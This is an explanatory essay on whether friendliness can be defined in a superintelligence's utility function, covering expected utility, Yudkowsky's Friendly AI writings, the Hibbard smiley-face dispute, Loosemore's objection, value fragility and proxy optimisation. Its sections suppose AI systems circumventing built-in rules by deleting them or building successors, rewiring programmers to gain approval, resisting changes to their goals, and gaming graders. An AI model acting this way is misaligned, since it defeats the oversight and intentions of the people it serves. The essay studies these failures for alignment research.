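# Defining "friendliness" in a utility function: is there a satisfactory criterion for an outcome humans would want?

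## What friendliness means and what a satisfactory definition must do

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a very powerful machine's goal is friendly if pursuing it leads to an outcome that is good by human standards. A friendly machine in this sense need not be warm, polite or even conscious, and a charming machine could have a disastrous goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) introduced the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and writers who use it mostly have in mind a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Such a system might surpass humanity in science, manufacturing, social skill and strategy. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that humans could then negotiate with it about as well as chimpanzees negotiate with humans. The future would depend on the system's goal.

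Theorists usually describe that aim with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A system that maximises a utility function steers towards whatever outcome the function ranks highest, even if its designers never imagined it. Defining friendliness therefore means finding a function, or a procedure for arriving at one, that gives the highest rank to an outcome humans would want.

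### Utility and expected utility

Actions rarely have certain results, so a maximiser has to weigh outcomes by their chances. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the act times the utility of the outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home means either getting wet, worth 0, or walking dry and free, worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now has an expected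 utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

To guide a machine's choices under uncertainty, a definition of friendliness must specify how much better one possible future is than another, as well as which is better. Two people may agree that a flourishing civilisation is better than a stagnant one, and that a stagnant one is better than extinction, but still disagree about whether to risk extinction for a chance of flourishing.

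Gambles can measure these distances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Someone offers her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4, and none of her decisions change.

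The method assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences justify the assumption. They set four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
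- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both come with the same chance of some third thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if its choices can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

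Each condition has some appeal. An agent who breaks transitivity can trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, so it ends up with what it had at the start and less money. Some people reject continuity because they deny that they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness is harder to defend when the options are very different. Few people have a settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires one. A utility function for a superintelligence would have to settle a vast number of such comparisons.

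The theorem does not specify what anyone should want. Its four conditions constrain how preferences fit together but not their content, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can meet them as well as a benevolent agent can. The theorem also provides no way to compare people. Two travellers may rank the three cities identically, lotteries included, while one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, nothing in their utility numbers reveals the difference. So nobody can build a utility function for humankind just by adding up individual ones. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, a limit that Leonard Savage removed in 1954 with further conditions covering an agent's own beliefs. And an agent that one can represent as a maximiser need not actually contain a utility function, because other representations,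 in which the agent maximises something else, may fit the same choices.

The framework does give us a way to state the question. If a superintelligence has coherent preferences, some utility function describes them, and whether humans would want the outcome depends on which function it is.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily arrive at good goals by itself. He draws on David Hume's 1739 observation of a gap between claims about what is and claims about what ought to be. An agent's utility function holds information that its beliefs do not. A mind that prefers a galaxy of diverse and mostly happy beings to a galaxy of paperclips must somewhere compare the two, and another mind with the same knowledge and planning skill could rank them the other way. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call intelligence and motivation "logically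 orthogonal axes", and add that intelligent but immoral humans are easy to find. The argument establishes that brilliant minds with terrible goals are possible, but not how often real engineering would produce them. Some moral realists, who think that certain moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, would reply that a good enough reasoner would find those truths and act on them. A designer who relies on that reply makes the outcome depend on a contested philosophical claim.

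### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

In 2001 Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The term covered any outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly. He did not want it to suggest a particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In his working model, which he called volition-based Friendliness, the machine avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration and tries to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

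Three years later, the emphasis had moved from behaviour to the goal behind it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described Friendliness as the objective the designers are trying to achieve. He proposed that this objective be, roughly, what humankind would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. He also conceded that "Artificial Intelligence" had become a misleading label and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, though that name did not catch on.

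The term "Friendly AI" gave way to "AI alignment" around 2015. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, lists the older term among other names for the field, which studies how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes. The word "alignment" evokes a rocket that, once built, still has to be pointed somewhere. Yudkowsky thought a rival name, "control problem", sounded as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. The narrower phrase "value alignment problem", which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, refers to matching a machine's preferences to human ones, perhaps in an idealised form.

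The change of name did not settle the old question. On the same page, Yudkowsky treats "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea still under debate, and the debate has continued. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) start by asking whether AI systems can be aligned to human values at all. They observe that no one can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, as reaching a fully aligned end state would require.

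### Choosing a goal and getting a machine to adopt it

People trying to give a machine a good goal may choose a bad one, or they may choose well and fail to get the machine to adopt it. Suppose the designers want people to be happy. If they write a function that counts smiles, and the machine manufactures smiles by the trillion, they chose the wrong goal. They might instead have a sound account of happiness but fail to convey it, for example by training the machine on pictures of smiling people, from which it learns the goal of making smile-shaped objects. Either mistake can give designers what they programmed "but not necessarily what we wanted", in Yudkowsky's phrase.

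The 2001 work makes an early version of this division. It separates the content of friendliness (making the right decision in a given case) from its acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and its structure (wanting to learn it). Yudkowsky thought content was the smallest part of the design. He suggested that even a teacher working from gut instinct might convey the content to a machine with the right structure, but he saw several ways this could go wrong.

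By 2004 he had revised the list, and Friendly AI now required keeping a goal stable while a system rewrites itself, choosing "something nice to do with the AI", and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by accident. He called the last of these the hard part and ranked the choice of goal midway in theoretical difficulty. Defining Friendliness, he wrote, "is a life-or-death problem, but not the life-or-death problem". Until someone can make a superintelligence pursue a chosen goal, he argued, the designers' intentions don't affect what happens, and arguing about them is a pleasant distraction. He compared it to explaining why one wants to fly to London, which is much easier than explaining a Boeing 747. He still thought the choice mattered. Most revolutions that succeed go on to fail at being nice, he noted, and a project that solved every technical problem but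 picked a bad goal would have achieved nothing.

The question of whether a satisfactory definition of friendliness exists concerns only which goal to choose. We can therefore assume that engineers are able to install any goal exactly as written, and ask whether any goal would be safe to install. This assumption is far from true, but it is useful because better engineering cannot fix a goal that would end badly even if installed perfectly.

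### Three tests

A satisfactory criterion of friendliness has to be definable, desirable and acceptable. It is definable if it is exact enough for a machine to apply without relying on a human's sense of what the words mean. It is desirable if the outcome is good when a powerful system maximises it, which is a much stricter test than being a decent rule of thumb. It is acceptable if its advocates can defend it to the people it affects. The physicist Max Tegmark has asked for a goal that is both definable and desirable. The criterion must also be acceptable because a superintelligence's goal would bind everyone, including people who had no say in it.

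It is easy to satisfy only one of the two demands, precision and acceptability. The number of paperclips in existence is perfectly definable but worthless as a final goal. Few would object to Yudkowsky's quick summary of friendliness in 2001, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he admitted that he had written it for fellow humans and that it would make no sense to an infant machine. He illustrated the problem with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which no one may interfere with a self-aware citizen without consent. He asked of both "self-aware" and "consent", "defined how?" He also asked whether citizens who slide into madness too deep to ask for help could have seen it coming and authorised help in advance. Each answer is another part of the definition, and human readers supply most of them without noticing. A function that precisely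 captured one nation's ideals could still fail on acceptability, because it might lead to a future that the nation would admire but that gave everyone else no reason to live in it.

Yudkowsky set similar requirements in 2001. Definitional feasibility, as he called it, requires a definition to settle at least the cases on which human intuitions already agree. He guessed that 95% of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, so a definition must at least count that as unfriendly. Navigational feasibility requires a result at least as good as any living human would devise. Normative political feasibility requires that whatever the definition leaves undecided matter little to any individual, compared with the gain that everyone shares.

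These demands are weaker in some respects. A definition could agree with common intuition about extermination and still be far too vague to program. The political requirement relies on the shared gain being large enough to make quarrels over the remainder unimportant. That may satisfy people who disagree about how to divide wealth, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who regards the outcome as a desecration, because a larger share of the benefits does not address that objection.

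### Desirable to whom, and when

An outcome that people consider desirable may not be desirable, and the 2001 text uses both ideas. Its glossary ties Friendliness to what "a human would view as benevolent", but elsewhere Yudkowsky imagines a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that does the friendly thing even if all of its programmers are wrong about what that is. Such an AI needs a standard beyond its programmers' opinions, which the glossary definition does not obviously provide.

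Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility as a measure of what an agent prefers, but the philosopher John Broome treats it as a measure of how good outcomes objectively are. The mathematics of decision theory is the same on either reading, and choosing between them is a matter for ethics.

Some disagreements about what is desirable are really disagreements about facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. A definition of friendliness can leave such disputes to the machine, but not those that would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Nobody knows how many disputes would remain.

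If human judgment is the standard, the definition must also specify whose judgment counts and when. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine that the ancient Greeks had built the first superintelligence and given it their own values as its final goal. The Greeks would have approved of the result, but people today, who think the abolition of slavery was moral progress, would call that result a tragedy. Muehlhauser and Bostrom see no reason to think present values are beyond similar correction. Their example counts against treating any one generation's judgment as final, though it assumes that the later judgment is better, which an ancient Greek might dispute.

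The moment at which we judge what people want matters for single individuals too. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His request points to box A, but he would be happier on opening box B, and would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. His later satisfaction and his informed request favor the same box here, but these two standards can disagree when a superintelligence is involved, because a system powerful enough to remake the world could also remake the people who judge it. Their satisfaction afterwards would then be poor evidence that it had done well. Asking people beforehand avoids this danger but leaves them to judge a future they may not understand.

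## What maximising a simple goal would produce

Moral philosophers have long proposed simple goals as worth aiming for, such as pleasure, the absence of suffering or the satisfaction of desires. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests these proposals with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie tells someone that it will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the person has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

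Muehlhauser and Helm describe a "Golem Genie", named after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has two dangerous properties, superpower and literalness, and they think a superintelligence would have both. Superpower means that it can reshape reality, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. Literalness means that it follows only precisely specified rules and values, so it violates common sense. They see common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans happen to have and that an artificial mind may lack.

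In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher turned the story into an argument. He argued that doom is likely if something vastly more powerful than humans has goals that undermine human goals, and that any superintelligence humans build will probably have both that power and such goals. The claim about goals needs the most support, and Muehlhauser and Helm support it by working out what would happen under various goals.

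### Pleasure, suffering and desire

A designer who wants a machine to maximise pleasure must first define pleasure. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm draw on, a sensation is not pleasant in itself. Certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add a "pleasure gloss" to it. The utility function could therefore measure the amount of gloss in human brains. A superintelligence could increase it with drugs, surgery or nanotechnology until every sensation was as pleasant as possible. Alternatively, it could rebuild human brains so that the gloss attached to one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. People would feel wonderful but would no longer learn, make or achieve anything, or spend time with each other.

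The definition could instead cover any reward signal, whether in the brain's dopamine system or in the circuits of a digital mind. Humans would then be an inefficient use of material, and the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it can hold. That outcome would contain no people and perhaps no pleasure, since a high number in a circuit need not feel like anything.

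Some philosophers still defend hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only good, and a convinced hedonist might welcome a universe full of blissful minds. Muehlhauser and Helm object that most people recoil from such worlds, which suggests that people value other things too. The hedonist can reply that this reaction is a prejudice. But the goal would still fail the test of acceptability, because the people whose brains the machine rebuilt would have had no reason to agree.

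Minimising suffering would have a worse result. Suppose the utility of an outcome is minus the total amount of human suffering in it. A world with no people would get the highest possible score, zero, while a world of ten billion happy people, one of whom has a toothache, would score slightly less. The machine would therefore look for a way to kill everyone painlessly. The function leaves out everything good in a life, so losing it wouldn't lower the score.

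A machine that maximises desire satisfaction could change the world to match people's desires or change their desires to match the world. Its utility function counts a desire as satisfied only if the desired thing really happens, not if the person merely believes it has. This goal looks safer because people supply its content themselves, but changing their desires may be much easier than changing the world. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world satisfies them all, and different people's desires conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. If the machine rewired everyone to want only to lie on the ground, both difficulties would disappear and everyone would get what they wanted, but they would have lost any say in what they wanted.

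The designer could count only the desires that people have today. That removes the reward for rewiring, but it leaves the inconsistencies and conflicts in place and ties the future to whatever people wanted on the day the machine started. Muehlhauser and Helm still base the goal on desires, but they recommend theories that count what people would want under better conditions.

### Rules

Many people's first idea is to forbid bad outcomes with rules, which can conflict with one another or fail to cover a case. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Even the first law alone can be impossible to follow when every available action, including doing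 nothing, harms someone.

Muehlhauser and Helm add an objection that applies only to very capable machines. If the designers impose the rules as outside limits on how the machine pursues some other goal, the rules are obstacles to that goal, and the machine has a reason to get around them. It could delete the code that contains them or build a new machine without them. To prevent this, the designers would have to out-think a superintelligence. They could instead make the rules part of the goal, but then someone has to define "harm" and "human". If harm means pain in the nervous system, the machine can prevent it by the same methods it would use to maximise pleasure or minimise suffering.

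Muehlhauser and Helm list a dozen or so moral theories they did not try, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and Kantian ethics, and they admit they cannot show that every theory would fail. The failures they did find have a common cause. Each function measures one thing that people care about, and the machine gives up everything else to get more of it.

### The dispute over smiling faces

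Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought that laws would fail. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the rules on its own behaviour, and proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the behaviour that led to it. He warned against making average happiness the goal, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where they need it.

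Hibbard restated the plan the following year in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*. He compared it to democracy, which trusts people to judge their own interests. He also expected the machines to simulate the future so they could weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness, as people do.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would be fatal. In May 2003, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted when replying, he objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy the goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well while it was too weak to replace humans with mannequins. In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

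In an email to several public mailing lists that June, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He added that he had changed the design in 2004. One set of processes would now keep relearning what humans and their happiness look like, rewarded by human agreement, and another would learn how to produce happiness as the first defined it. His public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

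Yudkowsky (2006) answered that no separate intelligence inside the machine reviews the code and returns it if it is wrong: "The AI *is* the code." A few days later, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as someone wishes. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smile from a picture of a molecular smiley because the pixels differ, but the pictures alone don't determine whether both count as smiles.

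Yudkowsky developed this more fully two years later. *Magical Categories* (2008) imagines training a machine on pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine later encounters molecular smileys. One rule that fits the training pictures includes the smileys and another excludes them, so which rule the machine picks depends on how it generalises. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into positive and negative.

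In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had already given his best answer to the worry about misclassification. He argued that humans agree widely on what counts as a human, or they could not understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories will learn to classify as they do, at least where they agree. This reply is reasonable, because Yudkowsky's counting argument shows only that the data do not force a good learner to generalise as humans do, not that it must generalise differently.

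*Magical Categories* also makes an argument that does not depend on mistakes in classification. Suppose the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix a human face in a permanent smile and make copies. Yudkowsky thinks the 2004 design has the same weakness, because the machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, meaning a measurable goal that stands in for the one the designer intends, so detecting smiles more accurately would not make the machine pursue happiness.

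Hibbard later gave up the plan for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face story, and now called it moot. The problem he conceded is more damaging than the smiley faces, because it would arise even if the machine recognised long-term life satisfaction perfectly. Muehlhauser and Helm's desire-satisfier fails in the same way.

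### The objection that the machine would know better

Loosemore (2014) makes a more general version of Hibbard's charge of contradiction in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He considers a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and concludes that it should rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. He says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion.

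Loosemore attributes the mistake to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a machine never doubts a conclusion it has reached. He considers Muehlhauser and Helm's "literalness" a clear statement of it. He argues that a real superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it must cut its searches short. It would therefore have good reason to believe its programmers when they protest that the dopamine drip is a design error. If it knew all this and still treated its conclusions as certain, it would contradict itself. Loosemore predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. A forum version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, predicts only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

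The usual reply is that the machine would accept the protest as true and carry on. In the formula for expected utility, beliefs enter through the probabilities and goals through the utilities. When the programmers object to the drip, the machine learns that they meant something else and may try to stop the machine. It adjusts its plans, but its utility function still assigns the same value to a world of drugged humans. One commenter on the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argued that the machine will understand that its programmers now see the goal as a mistake, but it has no goal of doing what they intended. Nick Bostrom gives the same answer in *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12*. A machine with the goal of making people smile may know that its makers did not want it to tamper with facial muscles, but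 its goal is still to make people smile.

People behave in a similar way. They can learn that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives.

The reply also answers Loosemore's prediction about redesign. A machine that maximises pleasure would judge a change to its own goals by how much pleasure would result. If a gentler version of itself would produce less, it has a reason not to become that version. Self-doubt could change its behaviour if its designers had told it to treat the stated goal as evidence of what they really wanted. But that is a different goal, and they would have to install it before the machine was clever enough to help them write it.

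Loosemore makes a stronger point about a machine that must check with its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had argued that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why it would do that before asking, when it was told to ask first. The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If they tell the machine to maximise the programmers' approval, it has a reason to rewire them, because that would increase approval. If they require it to ask before every action, including any that would affect the programmers, it may not skip asking for the sake of efficiency. The designers would still have to define what counts as asking and what counts as a free answer.

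Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives another argument against the idea that a machine would take its goal literally. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for that. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. Designers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its final goal for itself, by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning gives ethics some influence over the goal and makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. But he concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, since the philosopher Allan Gibbard has described a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

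### Literalness and present-day systems

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that fulfils requests literally by resetting time until the specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

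Current language models don't misunderstand people in this way. Someone who asks one how to get his mother out of a burning building will get advice that assumes she should survive, even though the request didn't say so. So one part of literalness, the idea that a machine can understand only precise specifications, no longer fits the most capable systems. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky denied ever predicting that such systems would have this limitation. He wrote that his point was how much information a machine's goals would have to contain, regardless of what the machine could understand.

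The part that concerns motivation is harder to assess. The Golem Genie acts on a goal that somebody wrote down. As Danaher pointed out, the argument assumes that designers can write a machine's goals separately from the machinery that pursues them, which may not be true in practice. Developers train a language model on text and then on graded answers, and its tendencies come from that training rather than from a written utility function. Loosemore expected safer machines to work by balancing many weak constraints, and a trained network is closer to that than to a machine with a single stated goal. But a grade is also a proxy for what people want. Training strengthens whatever earns good grades, so a system that understands its graders well can learn to please them without doing what they wanted.

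Developers may not need to build a maximiser at all. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that even minor flaws may be a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. It argues that developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions in safe ways, because these would remain safe with much more error in their motives. If that works, the Golem Genie's results would still hold for maximisers but would not apply to the systems people build.

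An obedient machine that understood its users perfectly would still serve whoever gave the instructions. By 2012 this had become Hibbard's main concern. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he worried less that a machine would fail to learn human values than that it would accurately learn the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominate everyone else on their behalf.

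## How much is lost when one human value is left out

A designer who sees that pleasure or smiles leave out too much may try a longer list of goals. Whether that works depends on how much there is to list and how bad the result is if the list is almost right. The complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures what humans care about. The fragility of value is the claim that if a machine maximises a goal that omits or slightly misstates one important human value, the outcome will be worth little. Values could be complex without being fragile, just as a stew with forty ingredients can still be decent without the parsley.

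### A long list of goods

The American philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, the list is incomplete and only a study of human minds could finish it.

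A shorter theory might still generate Frankena's whole list, but one based on pleasure is a poor candidate because most people recoil from a universe of blissful minds. Arbital's *Complexity of value* adds that many items on the list have no obvious simple definition that separates valuable forms from worthless ones. It concludes that the list would not fit into a page of Python code, but acknowledges that proving this would require an agreed account of what moral claims are.

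The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, even after people have reflected on them and removed their inconsistencies. This means that the shortest computer program that produces those preferences is long. A randomly chosen utility function would therefore be very unlikely to favour a diverse civilisation of conscious beings with interesting lives.

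In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky pictured a utility function that adds up hundreds of components, one for each drive in human psychology. A designer who writes ten commandments gives the machine copies of the first ten components. These copies are inexact, but the larger problem is that the machine gives no weight to components 11 to 245. Yudkowsky compared the result to the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He admitted that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so even a complete list would fit them imperfectly.

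The length of a full description of human values need not, by itself, prevent a designer from specifying them. Language models already store a vast amount of information about what people value, and nobody had to list it by hand. If a nearly correct goal led to a nearly ideal future, the complexity of human values would only make the work slower and more expensive.

### The argument for fragility

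Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a nearly correct goal can be almost worthless. His argument has four premises:

- Human value has many parts that do not reduce to one another.
- Some of these parts are indispensable, so that a future without any one of them has almost no worth.
- Most possible minds lack these parts, which come from the particular history of human evolution.
- A powerful maximiser will not add a part that its goal lacks, because it judges every change by the goal it already has.

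He concluded that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morality shapes it.

Yudkowsky supported the premise that some parts of human value are indispensable with imagined minds. One has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky said he was not sure that this last mind is possible. He also said that not every such omission would destroy all value.

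Boredom also illustrates the premise about evolution. Any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things while it is still learning which are best. Once it has found the best option, an ordinary maximiser would just repeat it. Humans want novelty even then, and Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to turn exploration from a useful strategy into something people want for its own sake.

Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011; longer version published as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*) that people may overlook how much a good goal has to contain because they only consider options that are already tolerable. Someone who asks for a happy world doesn't think to rule out a world of drugged bodies in jars. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he compared an almost complete list of values to a ten-digit phone number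 with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

The premise about indispensable values is the most doubtful, because it rests on readers' reactions to a few imagined worlds, each of which lacks one value entirely. Those reactions are weak evidence about a world with slightly too little novelty, or about values less central than consciousness.

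### Products and averages

How much one missing value matters depends on how values combine. Suppose a future scores 1 on three values and 0 on a fourth. Its worth is 0 if we multiply the scores and 0.75 if we average them. If the fourth value scores 0.9 instead, the product is 0.9 and the average is 0.975, so a small error does little harm under either rule. But small errors accumulate in a long product. With 245 values that each score 0.99, the average is still 0.99, but the product is about 0.085.

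Yudkowsky's 2004 picture treats total value as a sum of 245 components. If they all count equally, a future that fully satisfies ten of them but none of the others achieves about 4% of the possible value, which is a strong argument against short lists. But a future that satisfies 244 of them achieves 99.6%, so the sum doesn't support the claim that one omission is fatal. The phone number analogy is more like a product, since one wrong digit makes the whole call fail, just as one factor of zero makes a product zero.

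Human values probably combine in both ways, some by multiplying and others by adding. Endless repetition seems to spoil the other goods in a life, as multiplying by zero would, but a world without honours and reputations might be only somewhat poorer. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* applies a similar distinction to values that do not scale, which extra resources soon stop increasing. A designer planning for a galaxy would lose little by leaving those values out if they simply add to the total, but must include them if they multiply the worth of values that do scale.

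Adding something irrelevant to a complete goal can be much safer than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* considers a machine that maximises U + W, where U is the correct utility function and W is unrelated to it. Suppose W always lies between 0 and 1. If o* is the best outcome by U and the machine chooses o, then

U(o) + W(o) ≥ U(o*) + W(o*)

W differs by at most 1 between any two outcomes, so U(o) is at least U(o*) − 1. If one unit is a small amount on U's scale, the machine's choice is nearly as good as the best. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, but fragile while someone is still trying to define them.

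A reply to that essay points out that a world can produce plenty of something without aiming at it. Modern economies emit a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. Similarly, a machine whose goal omits friendship might leave friendships alone, or friendships might even help it achieve that goal.

The website Reducing Suffering argues that a machine with almost human values might create far more suffering than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. A universe of paperclips contains nobody who can suffer, but a machine whose goal involves minds and has one detail wrong may fill the universe with miserable ones. If so, bringing a goal closer to human values does not always improve the result.

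### Why maximising a proxy hurts what it omits

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Exam marks usually reflect how well pupils are educated. But a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get higher marks without better-educated pupils, because teachers under pressure find other ways to raise marks. A superintelligence would search for such ways much more thoroughly.

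*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for goals that leave things out. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further and spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes. This answers the point about carbon dioxide when the omitted thing competes for resources with what the machine is optimizing.

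Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true worth is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, as a proxy for that worth. As an illustration, suppose both start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total rises to 20, when every attribute stands at 5, so anyone who checked early would conclude that the proxy worked well. The total then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two attributes at zero.

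The loss in this case is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will then eventually push the human's utility below any given level, provided the attribute's floor is low enough for that level. The conditions are plausible where each extra unit of a good matters less than the last or takes more resources to produce.

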